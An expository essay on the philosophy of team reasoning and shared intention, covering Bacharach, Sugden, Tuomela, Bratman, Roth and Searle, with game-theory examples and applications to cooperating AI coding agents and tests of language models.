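A circumspect reasoner may cooperate and then discover that the other player has defected. Sugden thinks that team reasoning should not expose people to this. In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), Sugden makes acting as a member conditional on assurance that the others have endorsed the same principle. Gold and Sugden call this mutually assured team reasoning, and its premises are roughly these:

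1. I identify with the group and acknowledge U as its objective.
2. Each of us has reason to believe that the others do the same, that they have reason to believe this of the rest, and so on.
3. Each of us has reason to believe, in the same layered way, that the others endorse and act on this very form of reasoning.
4. We all have reason to believe that one particular combination makes U highest, that the others have reason to believe it, and so on.

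Therefore, I should do my part of that combination.

Having reason to believe something means being able to infer it from what one already accepts, by rules one accepts. The second and third premises concern only *the others*. An agent that is still deciding whether to cooperate cannot take its own cooperation as a premise.

The third premise refers to the schema it belongs to, which looks circular. Gold and Sugden compare the schema to a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early has committed itself, but it doesn't have to do anything until enough others join. Similarly, an agent can endorse this form of reasoning at any time, but it can't use the reasoning to decide what to do until it has assurance about the others.

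Public promises or experience could provide assurance. In a town where strangers usually give directions when asked, a newcomer has evidence that people take part in a shared practice of helping. Sugden argues that such assurance can exist even if nobody is obliged to join in. Gold stresses that assurance is separate from endorsement, since someone may be sure that the others will cooperate and still refuse to reason as one of them.

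Sugden's reasoner is also less committed to the group's aim. It is ready to help achieve U if the others are, but doesn't want U for its own sake, whereas Bacharach's reasoner adopts the aim and pursues it even when others don't do their part. At ω = 0.8, Bacharach's reasoner cooperates despite a one-in-five chance of ending up with nothing. Sugden's cooperates only if it has reason to believe that the other will, and Sugden's theory sets no minimum probability for this.

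Sugden also limits the group's objective. Gold reports in *Team Reasoning* that Sugden proposes counting a combination of actions as mutually beneficial if each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself and needs the others' participation to do so. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, each player can guarantee itself 6 by defecting. Mutual cooperation passes the test because each player gets 8, but lone cooperation fails because the cooperator gets 0.

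In Hi-Lo, though, the test is also passed when both players choose low, because each gets 1, while the most a player can guarantee alone is an expected 2/3, by choosing high a third of the time. The test therefore needs a further rule that favours the better combination. Sugden (2014), in *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, replaces the single function U with common interests, and lets team reasoners coordinate by following existing practices. This suits cases in which nobody could agree on one number, but a group may then follow a mediocre practice only because it is already established.

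### What AI agents could know about each other

If Agent A has to work with an agent it has never met, ω in Bacharach's theory could be the proportion of agents it might meet that would ask what the pair should do. Gold quotes a footnote in which Bacharach treats ω as the product of the probability that an agent identifies with the group and the probability that it then reasons as a team. Suppose an instruction to "think of yourselves as one team" gets agents to identify with the pair 80% of the time, but only 60% of those then work out the best combination. Then ω is 0.48, which is slightly too low for the cooperative protocol in the example.

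Bacharach's formula assumes that each agent identifies with the group independently, which is often wrong for AI agents. Two copies of one model with the same instructions may tend to match, with either both or neither identifying with the group. If they always match, neither cooperates alone, and the protocol is worth 8ω + 6(1 − ω), or 6 + 2ω.

| ω | Independent agents | Copies that always match |
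|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 6.96 | 7.6 |

Matching copies should therefore cooperate no matter how small ω is. Real copies would probably fall between the two columns, since they see different files and messages while they work.

A can usually observe B's messages, its code and perhaps its record on earlier tasks, but not the process that produced them. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no better evidence than a promise in Aumann's stag hunt, since a defector would make it too. A record of choosing high in Hi-Lo is also weak evidence, because an individual reasoner who assumes its partner is equally likely to choose high or low also chooses high. A record of giving up some of its own score to help a partner would be more informative, though an altruistic individual reasoner might do that too.

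A developer could provide assurance more directly by giving both agents the same file, containing the pair's objective, an instruction to do one's part if the other agent has the file, and a statement that both have it. This would work much like the treaty. A company could do the same for thousands of agents, and the file would then resemble the oath, because an agent would know that any stranger from the company had read the same words. But the file is evidence only of what the developer asked for, and an agent may ignore its instructions. A needs some record of how agents with that file behave, and no such record can form if they all wait for one before cooperating.

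### Does the reasoning make an intention collective?

People who decide what to do normally form an intention to do it. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that an intention is collective when it results from team reasoning, and that it need not have any special content.

Gold and Sugden arrive at this view through a problem with Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's earlier definition of a we-intention. Under this definition, roughly, I have a we-intention if I intend to do my part, believe that you will do yours, believe that you believe I will do mine, and so on. Gold and Sugden test the definition on Hawk–Dove, a game in which two individuals want the same resource. A dove offers to share it but backs down from a fight, and a hawk demands all of it.

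| | Second player: dove | Second player: hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player: hawk** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Suppose everyone knows that the first player nearly always plays hawk and the second nearly always plays dove. Each then intends its own part, expects the other's, and knows that the other expects the same. Tuomela and Miller's definition appears to count this as a we-intention, although one player is simply giving way to a bully. They also require each player to act so that the two succeed in their joint action, but Gold and Sugden find it unclear how this requirement would exclude the hawk-dove case.

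The players' reasoning shows that their intentions are not collective. The first player thinks, "The other will play dove, so hawk gets me 3 and dove gets me 2," which is individual reasoning. By the same standard, two players who both choose high in Hi-Lo may or may not have collective intentions. They do if each chooses high as its part in the best combination for the pair, but not if each assumes the other is equally likely to choose high or low.

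The proposal also suits agents with simple minds. Pacherie's *Intentional joint agency* (2013) notes that most accounts of shared intention require a sophisticated grasp of other people's thoughts, although young children seem to cooperate intentionally before they have it. Pacherie uses Bacharach's theory to build a "lite" notion of shared intention that requires less.

Critics, including Tuomela, object that people sometimes form collective intentions spontaneously rather than by reasoning. Gold replies that "reasoning" need not mean conscious deliberation. Economists and cognitive scientists often use the word to describe a system's goal and the logic behind its output, without specifying how the system computes that output. Someone can therefore count as a team reasoner without being able to state any premises.

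This reply makes the theory easier to apply to language models, whose written explanations may not show what produced their choices. But it makes the claim about origins harder to test. If an observer infers the reasoning from behaviour, and two pairs of agents both choose high, the observer needs other behaviour to tell the pairs apart. Aumann's stag hunt would provide it. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 4.5 from the stag and 7.5 from the hare, and so hunts the hare, while a team reasoner confident of its partner hunts the stag. The observer would then distinguish the pairs by their choices across many games rather than by how a single intention was formed.

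Team reasoning also has to cover what happens after the choice. In the repository case, A may discover halfway through that the agreed list is too slow. If A still identifies with the pair, it can run the schema again, and the best combination will now include a message to B. But nothing in the schema makes A keep identifying with the pair. Gold and Sugden suggest that Michael Bratman's theory describes the lasting commitment within which team reasoning takes place. On that theory, people intend a joint activity and fit their plans together as it unfolds.

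### Wanting the best for the group

Instructing A to care about the whole program may not make it a team reasoner. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, explains why, using Bacharach's distinction between a team benefactor and a team reasoner. A benefactor wants the best for the group but still asks "What should I do for us?", so it has to predict what the others will do. Two benefactors in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0 face a Hi-Lo game. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", and Bacharach calls the change from the first question to the second an agency transformation.

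According to Petersson, leading theories of shared intention do not capture this change. Bratman's cooperator intends "that we do it" but still decides from an individual point of view. Tuomela claims that acting in the "we-mode" gives the same results as team reasoning, but Petersson finds that two players who both choose low can meet all of Tuomela's published conditions. Each intends its part in a joint action that serves the group, given what the other does, and each expects the other to accept that action. Petersson doesn't think this refutes Bratman, who never set out to solve Hi-Lo, but it is a problem for Tuomela's claim.

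Petersson proposes that the group belongs to the perspective from which an agent holds an intention. Someone thinking about home after a phone call may say "It's raining". The sentence does not mention home, but whether it is true depends on the weather there. Similarly, if I intend to turn a page, I succeed only if I turn it, even though I am thinking about the page and not about myself. An intention held from the group's perspective would exist in one member's head but succeed only if *the group* did the thing. Agent A's aim "get the customer records working" is ambiguous in this way, since it may count as achieved when A's own code works, or only when A and B have together got the records working.

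This avoids treating "we-intentions" as a mystery and does not require an agent to have an elaborate concept of a group. But an agent that knows whose success counts must still work out the best combination before it can choose high. Petersson accepts that team reasoning has further conditions. The claim about benefactors also needs a limit, because an agent with Duijf's payoff for taking part chooses high even when it reasons as an individual.

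### What one agent can intend

Team reasoning is meant to end with an agent intending to do its part. Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, doubts that it can produce such an intention. To intend something is to settle that one will do it. If I intend that *we* go for a walk, I seem to be settling what you will do as well, which is not for me to decide. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, presents this as a threat to the other person's autonomy. If I intend only to walk at a certain pace, I could do that even if you fell and I left you on the ground. And if I intend to do "my part in our walk", I take for granted that you are walking with me, which our intentions were supposed to establish.

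Team reasoning seems to avoid this, because the agent intends only its own action, and the reasoning behind that intention makes it collective. Roth replies that the Hi-Lo table is misleading. A player can choose high whatever the other does, but nobody can dance half of a tango alone, or lift one end of a sofa too heavy for one person. In other cases the act is possible but pointless, such as leaving town to elope with someone who stays at home. An agent therefore cannot rationally intend its part without some warrant for thinking the others will do theirs.

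Roth considers two ways to supply the warrant. The first is for each agent to intend to choose high *if* the other does. But each could equally intend to choose low if the other does, so conditional intentions only restate the problem. The second is for each to predict from evidence that the other will choose high. But then each can decide to choose high by ordinary individual reasoning, which makes team reasoning unnecessary. Roth thinks the same objection applies to the premise that the other is a team reasoner, since that premise serves only to show what the other will choose.

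Roth leaves open the possibility of team reasoning. But if it is a distinct and rational way to think, a team reasoner must be entitled to presume, without evidence, that its partners think this way too, unless there is evidence that they don't.

The argument that evidence makes team reasoning redundant is much weaker outside Hi-Lo. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate gets a higher individual payoff by defecting (10 rather than 8). Only a team reasoner would conclude that it should cooperate. Even in Hi-Lo, A can predict B's choice from the fact that B is a team reasoner only by working out what a team reasoner would choose. If both agents merely responded to such predictions, both would choose high, but each would be wrong to believe that the other is a team reasoner.

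Circumspect reasoning offers another reply, since it requires a probability rather than certainty. A can decide to follow the protocol whatever B turns out to be. This works well for choosing a data format but badly for lifting a sofa, where A alone can only decide to try. An unsupported presumption would also be risky for AI agents. Developers can test how often agents with given instructions cooperate, and it would be odd to tell A to ignore the results.

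Roth, in *Proprietary Reasons and Joint Action*, also objects that theories of team reasoning wrongly rule out the reasons people often have for joining in, which are their own and mean nothing to their partners. Rival politicians, for example, might pass a law together for incompatible reasons. Sugden's version leaves some room for such reasons, because members only have to acknowledge the group's objective and may have private reasons for doing so. Bacharach's version leaves less, because members take on the objective as what they want. Two coding agents from competing companies could more easily meet Sugden's condition. Each could work towards a program that passes the tests, as long as the other did too, even if one company wanted the revenue and the other wanted the data.

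## What makes an agent reason as a member of a group

The schemas of team reasoning assume, without explaining, that the agent identifies with a particular group and that the group has a particular objective. A coding agent might identify with the pair it works in, with every agent its company runs, or with no group. Theorists disagree about what determines this and about whether an agent can have a good reason to identify with one group rather than another.

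### Seeing a problem as "ours"

According to Gold, an agent has to notice that it could act with others, treat this as relevant to its choice, and then act on it. Bacharach treats these steps as psychological processes, and on his account the agent never weighs up whether to reason as a team. Whether it does so depends on its frame, the set of concepts it uses when thinking about its situation, so an agent whose frame lacks the concept "we" cannot reason as a team.

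Bacharach thought that strong interdependence, a feature of some games, tends to bring the "we" frame to mind. In Gold and Sugden's (2007) summary, a game has this feature, roughly, if some combination of strategies Pareto-dominates one of its Nash equilibria, meaning that at least one player does better and nobody does worse. Hi-Lo has it because both players choosing high dominates both choosing low, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has it because mutual cooperation dominates mutual defection.

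If only pure equilibria count, this rough version excludes the original repository case, where two lists and two dictionaries both score 1. Neither equilibrium is worse than the other, yet the agents obviously share a problem. Counting the mixed equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random and expect only 1/2, would include the case. But it would also include Hawk–Dove, where the mixed equilibrium gives each player 5/3 and two doves would get 2 each. That may be acceptable, since Bacharach claimed only that strong interdependence makes group identification more likely.

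Other features of a situation discourage agents from reasoning as members of a group. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection sees a common interest, but one who looks at the other two outcomes sees that either player could double-cross the other. Bacharach compared the game to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit.

### Choosing a group

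If identification is something that merely happens to an agent, nobody can criticise an agent for identifying with the wrong group. Donald Regan's moral theory does allow such criticism. Regan holds that everyone ought to identify with all people and to want the greatest overall good, so the group and its objective are fixed in advance. Susan Hurley leaves both open. She holds that an agent should first settle which goals are worth pursuing, then survey the possible units of agency and help bring about whichever would best serve those goals.

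Gold sees two ways to read Hurley's view, and a difficulty with each. On the first, the goals are the individual's own, and Hurley has to explain why they take priority over the group's. On the second, morality supplies goals that belong to no agent in particular. But people usually reason as individuals, so each would rely on their own ethical views to say what those goals are, and the individual would again have priority.

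Others have sought a similar conclusion but admitted that they could not prove it. Elizabeth Anderson holds that morality requires people to identify with a community that includes all their other identities, but has no argument that rationality requires it. David Gauthier argues that rational players would follow a single set of directives that is efficient and divides the gains fairly, but concedes that this does not yet connect social morality with rational choice.

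People can also form a group by publicly committing themselves to it, as in Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment. Each member's commitment then gives it a reason to do its part, whether or not doing so serves its goals. Gold and Sugden point out that team reasoning would then no longer be purely instrumental. It would also be easier to say who is on the team, if people keep their commitments. But the account still has to explain what reason an agent has to commit itself.

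In practice, commitment and framing may be hard to tell apart. In notes for an unwritten chapter, Bacharach considered the question "Would you like to dance?" Gilbert would treat it as the start of an agreement, while for Bacharach it changes how the other person frames the situation. A message from one coding agent to another, such as "Shall we agree on a design?", could work either way.

### Browne's objection

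Browne (2018), in *Why Should We Team Reason?*, objects that the theory of team reasoning does not settle whether it is rational for an individual to join a team. The theory recommends choosing high in Hi-Lo and cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma to those who already belong to one.

Suppose an agent could choose to become a team reasoner. It would benefit only if this changed what its partner does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, a team reasoner that cooperates gets 8 instead of 10 if its partner cooperates, and 0 instead of 6 if its partner defects. In Hi-Lo, an agent that expects its partner to choose high will choose high anyway, so it gains nothing by becoming a team reasoner. But if its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with agents it can see are team reasoners, the agent gets 8 instead of 6 by becoming one, which is a good individual reason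 to do so as long as others can recognise team reasoners.

The best reply to Browne is that asking "Why should *I* reason as a team?" already takes the individual as the unit of agency. One could just as well ask why *we* should reason as individuals, when doing so gets each of us 6 instead of 8. Gold reports that Bacharach and Sugden both treat every goal as the goal of some agent, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose between the two questions. Sugden treats team reasoning as something a person may or may not endorse, not as valid for everyone, and says the same of individual reasoning.

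This reply shows that individual reasoning has no special status, but it gives an individual reasoner no reason to change. This gap matters less to a developer setting up two agents. The developer has goals before either agent does, and so can sensibly ask Hurley's question of whether two individual reasoners or a team would serve those goals better. The answer gives a reason to the developer rather than to the agents, who will reason as a team only if the developer manages to make them.

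### What the group wants

Bacharach requires at minimum that a group favour whatever is better for some members and worse for none. This is enough to rank the outcomes in Hi-Lo, but when members' interests conflict, the group also needs a way to weigh one member's payoff against another's. Many writers use the average of the members' payoffs, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum.

Changing one number in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows what this can involve. Let a lone defector get 20 instead of 10.

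| | Second player: cooperate | Second player: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 20 |
| **First player: defect** | 20, 0 | 6, 6 |

The total is now 16 if both cooperate, 12 if both defect and 20 if only one cooperates. To maximise the total, one member must get nothing so that the other can get 20. The total is the same whichever member makes this sacrifice, so simple team reasoning cannot determine who should.

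Gold notes that maximizing the sum of members' payoffs can explain real cases of self-sacrifice, such as a martyr dying for a cause. But John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism neglects the separateness of persons applies to this approach too. Sugden's alternative, mutual advantage, rules out such sacrifices because a lone cooperator gets less than the payoff of 6 it could guarantee itself.

Jurgis Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas formalise mutual advantage and add the requirement that the outcome be Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Both requirements are needed. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, the two one-sided outcomes are efficient, and only the mutual advantage requirement excludes them. In Hi-Lo, efficiency excludes the outcome where both players choose low, which Sugden's test alone does not.

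Mutual advantage becomes less clear if the players can toss a coin to decide who cooperates. Each then expects 10, which is better than the 8 from mutual cooperation, but the loser gets 0. The toss is therefore mutually advantageous when judged before the coin lands, but not after. Bacharach suggested, as a hypothesis for experiments, that players who know only each other's payoffs will adopt principles of fairness like those in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Nash's solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If they would otherwise both defect, mutual cooperation gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the coin toss gives 4 × 4 = 16, so Nash's solution favours the toss.

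For two coding agents run by one company, the sum of their scores may be the right objective, because the company loses nothing when one agent's score falls and the other's rises by more. Two companies that each supply an agent would have good reason to insist on mutual advantage.

### Acting for a group and acting as its member

An agent can want what is best for a group without reasoning as a member of it, as Bacharach's benefactor does. Tuomela builds a wider theory around a similar contrast. Someone in the I-mode thinks and acts as a private person. Someone in the pro-group I-mode does too, but at least partly for the group's benefit. Someone in the we-mode acts as a member of the group.

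Tuomela, in *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, gives the example of building a bridge. In the pro-group I-mode, each person has the goal that they build it together, and the "group's goal" is just a name for these matching goals. In the we-mode there is only one goal, the group's, and each member accepts it as "ours". Tuomela sets three conditions for this:

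- **Group reason.** Members act because the group has accepted the goal. If a club has decided to paint its clubhouse, that is a reason for a member to help, even one who does not privately care about the paint.
- **Collectivity.** The goal is achieved for one member only if it is achieved for all.
- **Collective commitment.** The members are bound to the goal together, and anyone who wants to drop out normally needs the group's permission.

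In the repository case, Agent A in the I-mode would aim to finish its own ticket. In the pro-group I-mode, it would want the whole program to work and would try to predict what B would do. In the we-mode, it would follow the design because the two had agreed on it, and would not abandon it without consulting B.

In *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning* (2010), Hakli, Miller and Tuomela argue that Bacharach's mathematics supports Tuomela's claim that the we-mode cannot be reduced to the I-mode. Suppose the group's payoff in Hi-Lo is the sum of the players' payoffs: 4 if both choose high, 2 if both choose low and 0 if they choose differently. Two players in the pro-group I-mode both want to maximise this sum, but each can conclude only that high is best if the other chooses high and low is best if the other chooses low. Both choosing low is therefore still an equilibrium.

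In the we-mode, a group playing Hi-Lo chooses among all four combinations of the players' choices. It can switch from both players choosing low to both choosing high, which no individual can do alone, so both choosing low is no longer an equilibrium. Tuomela relies on a theorem from Bacharach's 1999 paper, which compares teams with benefactors who reason individually. When the players are certain to act as a team, the only equilibrium is for both to choose high, while benefactors still have both equilibria.

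The certainty is important. Suppose that each agent identifies with the pair with probability ω, independently of the other, and that agents who do not identify with it choose low. If those who do identify with it also choose low, each player gets 1. If they choose high, each player's expected payoff is 2ω² + (1 − ω)², which is greater than 1 only when ω is above 2/3. Below that, everyone choosing low remains stable, even if some players are team reasoners.

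Ludwig objects that the argument does not treat the two kinds of reasoner alike. If both players choosing high is the only way to maximise the group's payoff, then choosing low can never maximise it. Two people who both intend to maximise the payoff, and who know this about each other, therefore know to choose high. Tuomela replies that the premise about choosing low needs to be reworded to say that if the other player chooses low, then choosing low achieves the most that the group can *still* get.

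The rewording is correct, but whether it answers Ludwig depends on what the players intend. If each intends that the two of them choose high, each already has a reason to do its part, but if each only wants the highest possible total, they cannot settle on a choice, as Tuomela describes.

Seumas Miller defends this second possibility in his review of Tuomela's *Social Ontology* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Miller argues that an individual can have ends that involve other people's actions as well as their own. If each player has the end that both choose high, and it is common knowledge that neither can achieve this alone, then each should intend to choose high. Each still reasons as an individual, and no collective agent is needed. Miller also finds Tuomela's notion of a "private" person obscure, because someone in the pro-group I-mode may openly share an end with others and depend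 on them to achieve it. In *Joint actions*, Miller (2023) questions whether Tuomela can separate the we-mode from the pro-group I-mode at all. If not, the broader contrast between the we-mode and the I-mode is also in doubt, because the pro-group I-mode is a kind of I-mode.

Miller's players solve Hi-Lo, but only because they aim at a *combination* of choices, which Bacharach's benefactors do not. The theorem therefore shows that it matters whether players aim at a combination or just rank the outcomes, but not that the agent that aims at the combination must be a "we".

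*Beyond team-directed reasoning* also casts doubt on the claim that the we-mode is irreducible. It shows that team reasoning recommends the same actions as one type of I-mode intention does, given suitable preferences, much as Duijf's payoff for taking part leads an individual to choose high. It also describes cases where pro-group intentions succeed but team reasoning fails to guarantee success.

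For example, suppose Agent A can keep or delete an old file, and Agent B can use the old file or a new one. The program crashes only if A deletes the old file and B uses it, and the other three combinations are equally good. A might delete the file as its part in "delete and use the new one", while B uses the old file as its part in "keep and use the old one". The program then crashes even though each agent did its part in a best combination. Two agents in the pro-group I-mode could avoid this by asking which action is safe whatever the other does, so that A keeps the file and B uses the new one. *Beyond team-directed reasoning* proposes a third type, "participatory intentions", and proves that these guarantee a best group action whenever either of the other two types does.

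According to *Solving Collective Action Problems*, we-mode and pro-group I-mode reasoning often agree when every member's contribution is necessary, but pro-group I-mode reasoning regularly does worse in large-group cases such as voting or cutting carbon emissions. One vote almost never changes the result, so a voter who wants the best for the group may see no harm in staying at home. If everyone reasons like this, the group loses the election. A we-mode reasoner asks which pattern of voting would be best for the group and then votes as part of it.

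### Experiments on people

People choose high in Hi-Lo so reliably that the game is nearly useless as a test of team reasoning. Gold cites two tasks from experiments by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in which 54 of 56 people chose high. Team reasoning predicts this, but so does cognitive hierarchy theory if its lowest-level players choose at random.

The Prisoner's Dilemma leaves more room for disagreement, but altruism and confidence in others can also produce cooperation there. Group identification may strengthen both. Colman and colleagues used games of this type to test team reasoning against individual reasoning, but Sugden pointed out that cognitive hierarchy theory predicted the same choices.

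Experimenters have therefore tried to make coordination harder. One way is to draw attention to the worse option, for example by calling it "rose" and telling people that most earlier players chose "rose". If many people then choose it, experimenters can test whether group identification leads more of them to choose the better one. Bacharach and Gerardo Guerra ran a small pilot of this kind, which gave team reasoning modest support. Other researchers added more options or gave the players unequal payoffs. Gold describes the results of four such experiments as mixed and hard to explain with any single theory.

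Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, used sets of cards marked with points. For example, a set might have three cards worth 10 points and one worth 9. Two players win the points only if they pick the very same card, but each sees the cards in a different order and cannot tell the tens apart. If both pick a ten, they match one time in three and expect about 3.3 points. If both pick the nine, they are sure to win 9, so a team reasoner should pick the nine. But a player who expects the other to pick at random from the four cards should pick a ten, which is worth 2.5 points on average, compared with 2.25 for the nine.

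This separates the theories less sharply than it seems to, because cognitive hierarchy theory also predicts the nine if the lowest-level players are even slightly drawn to the card that stands out. A player who expects the other to choose at random gives the nine a probability of 25%. If that rose to just over 27%, with the rest divided equally among the tens, the nine would be the better choice for an individual too.

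Only team reasoning predicts a link with group identification, so Thom and colleagues looked for one. In their first experiment, 632 British and American students played online for 5p a point. Some counted words such as "we" and "our" in a short text, had a partner of the same nationality and political preference, and shared a single die roll that could triple both partners' winnings. The others counted words such as "they" and each had their own die roll. This treatment did not have the expected effect. But players who felt closer to their partner, which they indicated by choosing between pairs of overlapping circles, made more of the choices that fit team reasoning. The correlation was 0.18, so closeness accounts for only about 3% of the variation in those choices. Players rated their closeness after the game, so trying to coordinate may have made them feel closer.

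In the second experiment, people came to the laboratory with a friend and played either with that friend or with a stranger. The correlation appeared again among strangers but not among friends, whose choices followed their expectations of what their partner would do. When the researchers grouped players with similar patterns of choices, 46.4% of strangers and 20.6% of friends fell into the group that fitted team reasoning. They decided on this analysis after seeing the earlier results, so it suggests a hypothesis rather than testing one. They offer a plausible explanation, which is that someone who knows their partner well can try to predict the partner's choice, while strangers have little to go on except the question of what the two of them should do.

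### Imitation and language models

A language model could also choose high in Hi-Lo because people do, without working out what would be best for the pair. Its training text probably includes discussions of the game that give high as the right answer. Sinishaw and colleagues suggested that copies of one model can coordinate because the same option stands out to each of them. Each copy can predict the other's choice from what it would choose itself.

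The card game could help separate these explanations. With five tens and one odd card, two players who both pick a ten expect 2 points, so team reasoners should pick the odd card only if it is worth more than 2. A model that has learned to pick whatever stands out would also pick it when it is worth 1. If the model is told that its partner chooses at random, every card is equally likely to match, so a model that is trying to maximize points should switch to a ten. Each copy would have to see the cards in its own random order, because otherwise two copies could match by both taking the third card, for example.

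A model might still pass these tests as an individual reasoner, by predicting that its partner will pick a valuable odd card. To check for this, an experimenter could ask for the model's prediction as well as its choice, then add to the prompt that the two players are one team. An individual reasoner should change its choice only if its prediction changes. If the choice changed but the prediction didn't, that would be better evidence of team reasoning than choosing high in Hi-Lo, however often, though the model might just have learned that people tend to choose differently when told they are a team.

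## Shared intention among individual agents

Team reasoning describes how agents might reach a joint choice, but not what keeps them committed to it afterwards. In a single person, intentions provide that commitment. Michael Bratman argues that two people can share an intention while each still plans as an individual.

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines two people walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside them. All three keep a similar pace and avoid bumping into one another. The stranger and one of the partners may each be doing what is best for themselves given what the other is doing, and this may be common knowledge, yet those two are not walking together. So an equilibrium with common knowledge isn't enough to make a walk shared. Bratman looks for a stronger condition that still does not depend on obligations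 between the partners.

### What an intention does

In Bratman's theory, intentions are parts of plans, which are usually incomplete. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives the example of planning to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan requires a ticket to Boston and rules out a ticket to Paris, but it can leave open how to get from the airport to her house. A rational planner finds the necessary means in time, keeps plans consistent with each other, and doesn't reopen a settled question without new information.

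Beliefs and desires work differently from intentions. People often want two things that they know they cannot have together, and this isn't irrational. An awkward guest may believe that they will offend someone at a party without looking for a way to do it. If I merely believe that something will happen, I can still choose an option that would prevent it, as long as I then change my belief. Intending it to happen, however, gives me a reason to rule that option out.

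### Bratman's conditions

A shared intention, for Bratman, is a set of linked intentions in the heads of different people. It does for them what an ordinary intention does for one person, by coordinating their actions and their planning. It also gives them a framework for bargaining, since two people who share an intention to cook dinner may still argue about what to cook. You and I share an intention to walk together if we meet these conditions:

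1. I intend that we walk, and you intend that we walk.
2. Each of us intends that we do so partly because of the other's intention.
3. Each of us intends that our more detailed plans fit together.
4. Each of us is disposed to help the other if necessary.
5. Each of us will keep our intention only as long as the other does.
6. Each of us responds to the other's intentions and actions in ways that keep the walk on course.
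7. All this is common knowledge between us.

The requirement about the other's intention excludes what Bratman calls the mafia case, in which each of us says "we are going for a walk" and twists the other's arm. The requirement about detailed plans excludes a subtler case, in which I want you to come to New York because you intend to, but plan to trick you into taking the train when you mean to drive. Our plans don't have to fit together yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that two people could share an intention on this account even if all their attempts to fit their plans together failed, though they would struggle to act on it.

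If I intend that we walk, I will normally be ready to help you, because your walking is part of what I intend. If you can't manage without my help, helping you is a means to my own end. Bratman allows for unusual cases in which any help would be too much trouble, but sets them aside.

Our intentions to walk together may depend on each other because the walk would be no fun alone, because neither of us could manage it alone, or because we promised. Bratman uses this dependence to answer the objection that I cannot intend what we do, since I cannot settle whether you do your part. If I know that you will keep your intention as long as I keep mine, and that we will walk if we both do, then I can help settle that we walk by keeping mine. You can do the same, and we each still control our own actions. This explains only how the two intentions last once they exist. Bratman does not claim that either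 one began because of the other, so the dependence does not help two Hi-Lo players who have not yet formed any intention.

Mutual responsiveness links the shared intention to the action. Two soldiers fighting to the death respond closely to each other, but not in pursuit of anything they both intend. *Joint Guidance* describes two roped climbers who have agreed to lean back and start their descent on the count of three. At "three" they both faint from fear, slump into the right position and descend in perfect time. The paper argues that theories based on collective intentions give no clear answer on whether this is a joint action. On Bratman's theory it is not, because the climbers were not responding to each other when they fell. Bratman also assumes that each person's contribution is intentional, and fainting is not.

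Bratman's central idea is that the content of my intentions includes your intentions and plans. The ordinary requirement that my plans be consistent then requires me to fit them with yours, without any special rules of group rationality. Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so there may be other ways to share an intention. The partners may also have different reasons for taking part.

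### Intending one's part

On Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's 1988 analysis, members of a group share an intention when each intends to do their own part and they hold matching beliefs about one another. In a counterexample from John Searle, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the graduates of a business school have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each intends to pursue their own interests and thereby do their part to help humanity. They seem to satisfy the analysis, but they then go their separate ways without sharing an intention. Requiring each graduate to intend their part *in a joint action* would exclude this case, but it would also assume the idea that the analysis was meant to explain.

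Searle concludes that we-intentions are a basic kind of intention. In Searle's example, Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours. Jones intends that "we" make the sauce by means of Jones's stirring, much as someone fires a gun by pulling the trigger. This account is meant to let Jones intend the whole activity without intending Smith's pouring or believing that stirring alone is enough to make the sauce.

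A person can have a we-intention alone. I may we-intend to push a stalled car with you when you are only leaning on it to stretch, or even when I am hallucinating you. So people share an intention only if their we-intentions match. If I we-intend that we go to the beach and you we-intend that we spend the day in the library, we share no intention. Searle says little about what else must connect us. Bratman's conditions supply those connections, and they use ordinary intentions, about which philosophers already have a worked-out theory.

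### The Hawk–Dove counterexample

Gold and Sugden argue against all three accounts with the Hawk–Dove game. In their example, everyone knows that whoever is in the first position nearly always plays hawk, demanding the whole resource, and that whoever is in the second nearly always plays dove, backing down. Each player is then right about what the other intends, and intends the best reply to it.

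On Searle's account, the first player might we-intend that "we" play hawk and dove by means of playing hawk itself. Searle would reply that we-intentions involve cooperation towards a collective goal, but he does not analyse either concept. The argument against Bratman's account takes more steps.

1. The first player intends the outcome in which it plays hawk and the other plays dove.
2. It believes that this will happen partly because the second player intends the same outcome.
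3. The second player has the matching intention and belief.
4. Their plans fit together, because both can carry them out.
5. All this is common knowledge.

So the players seem to share an intention, although one is simply giving way to a threat. Repeating the game does not solve this problem, because "hawk in every round" and "dove in every round" also fit together, and each player can treat its move in a round as one step of a longer plan.

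Gold and Sugden make a similar point against Tuomela and Miller with the example of two people who harvest a renewable resource, such as fish. Each takes a large catch, correctly expecting the other to do the same, and together they deplete the stock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Tuomela and Miller on this case, arguing that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma like this one do not see themselves as doing their part in anything.

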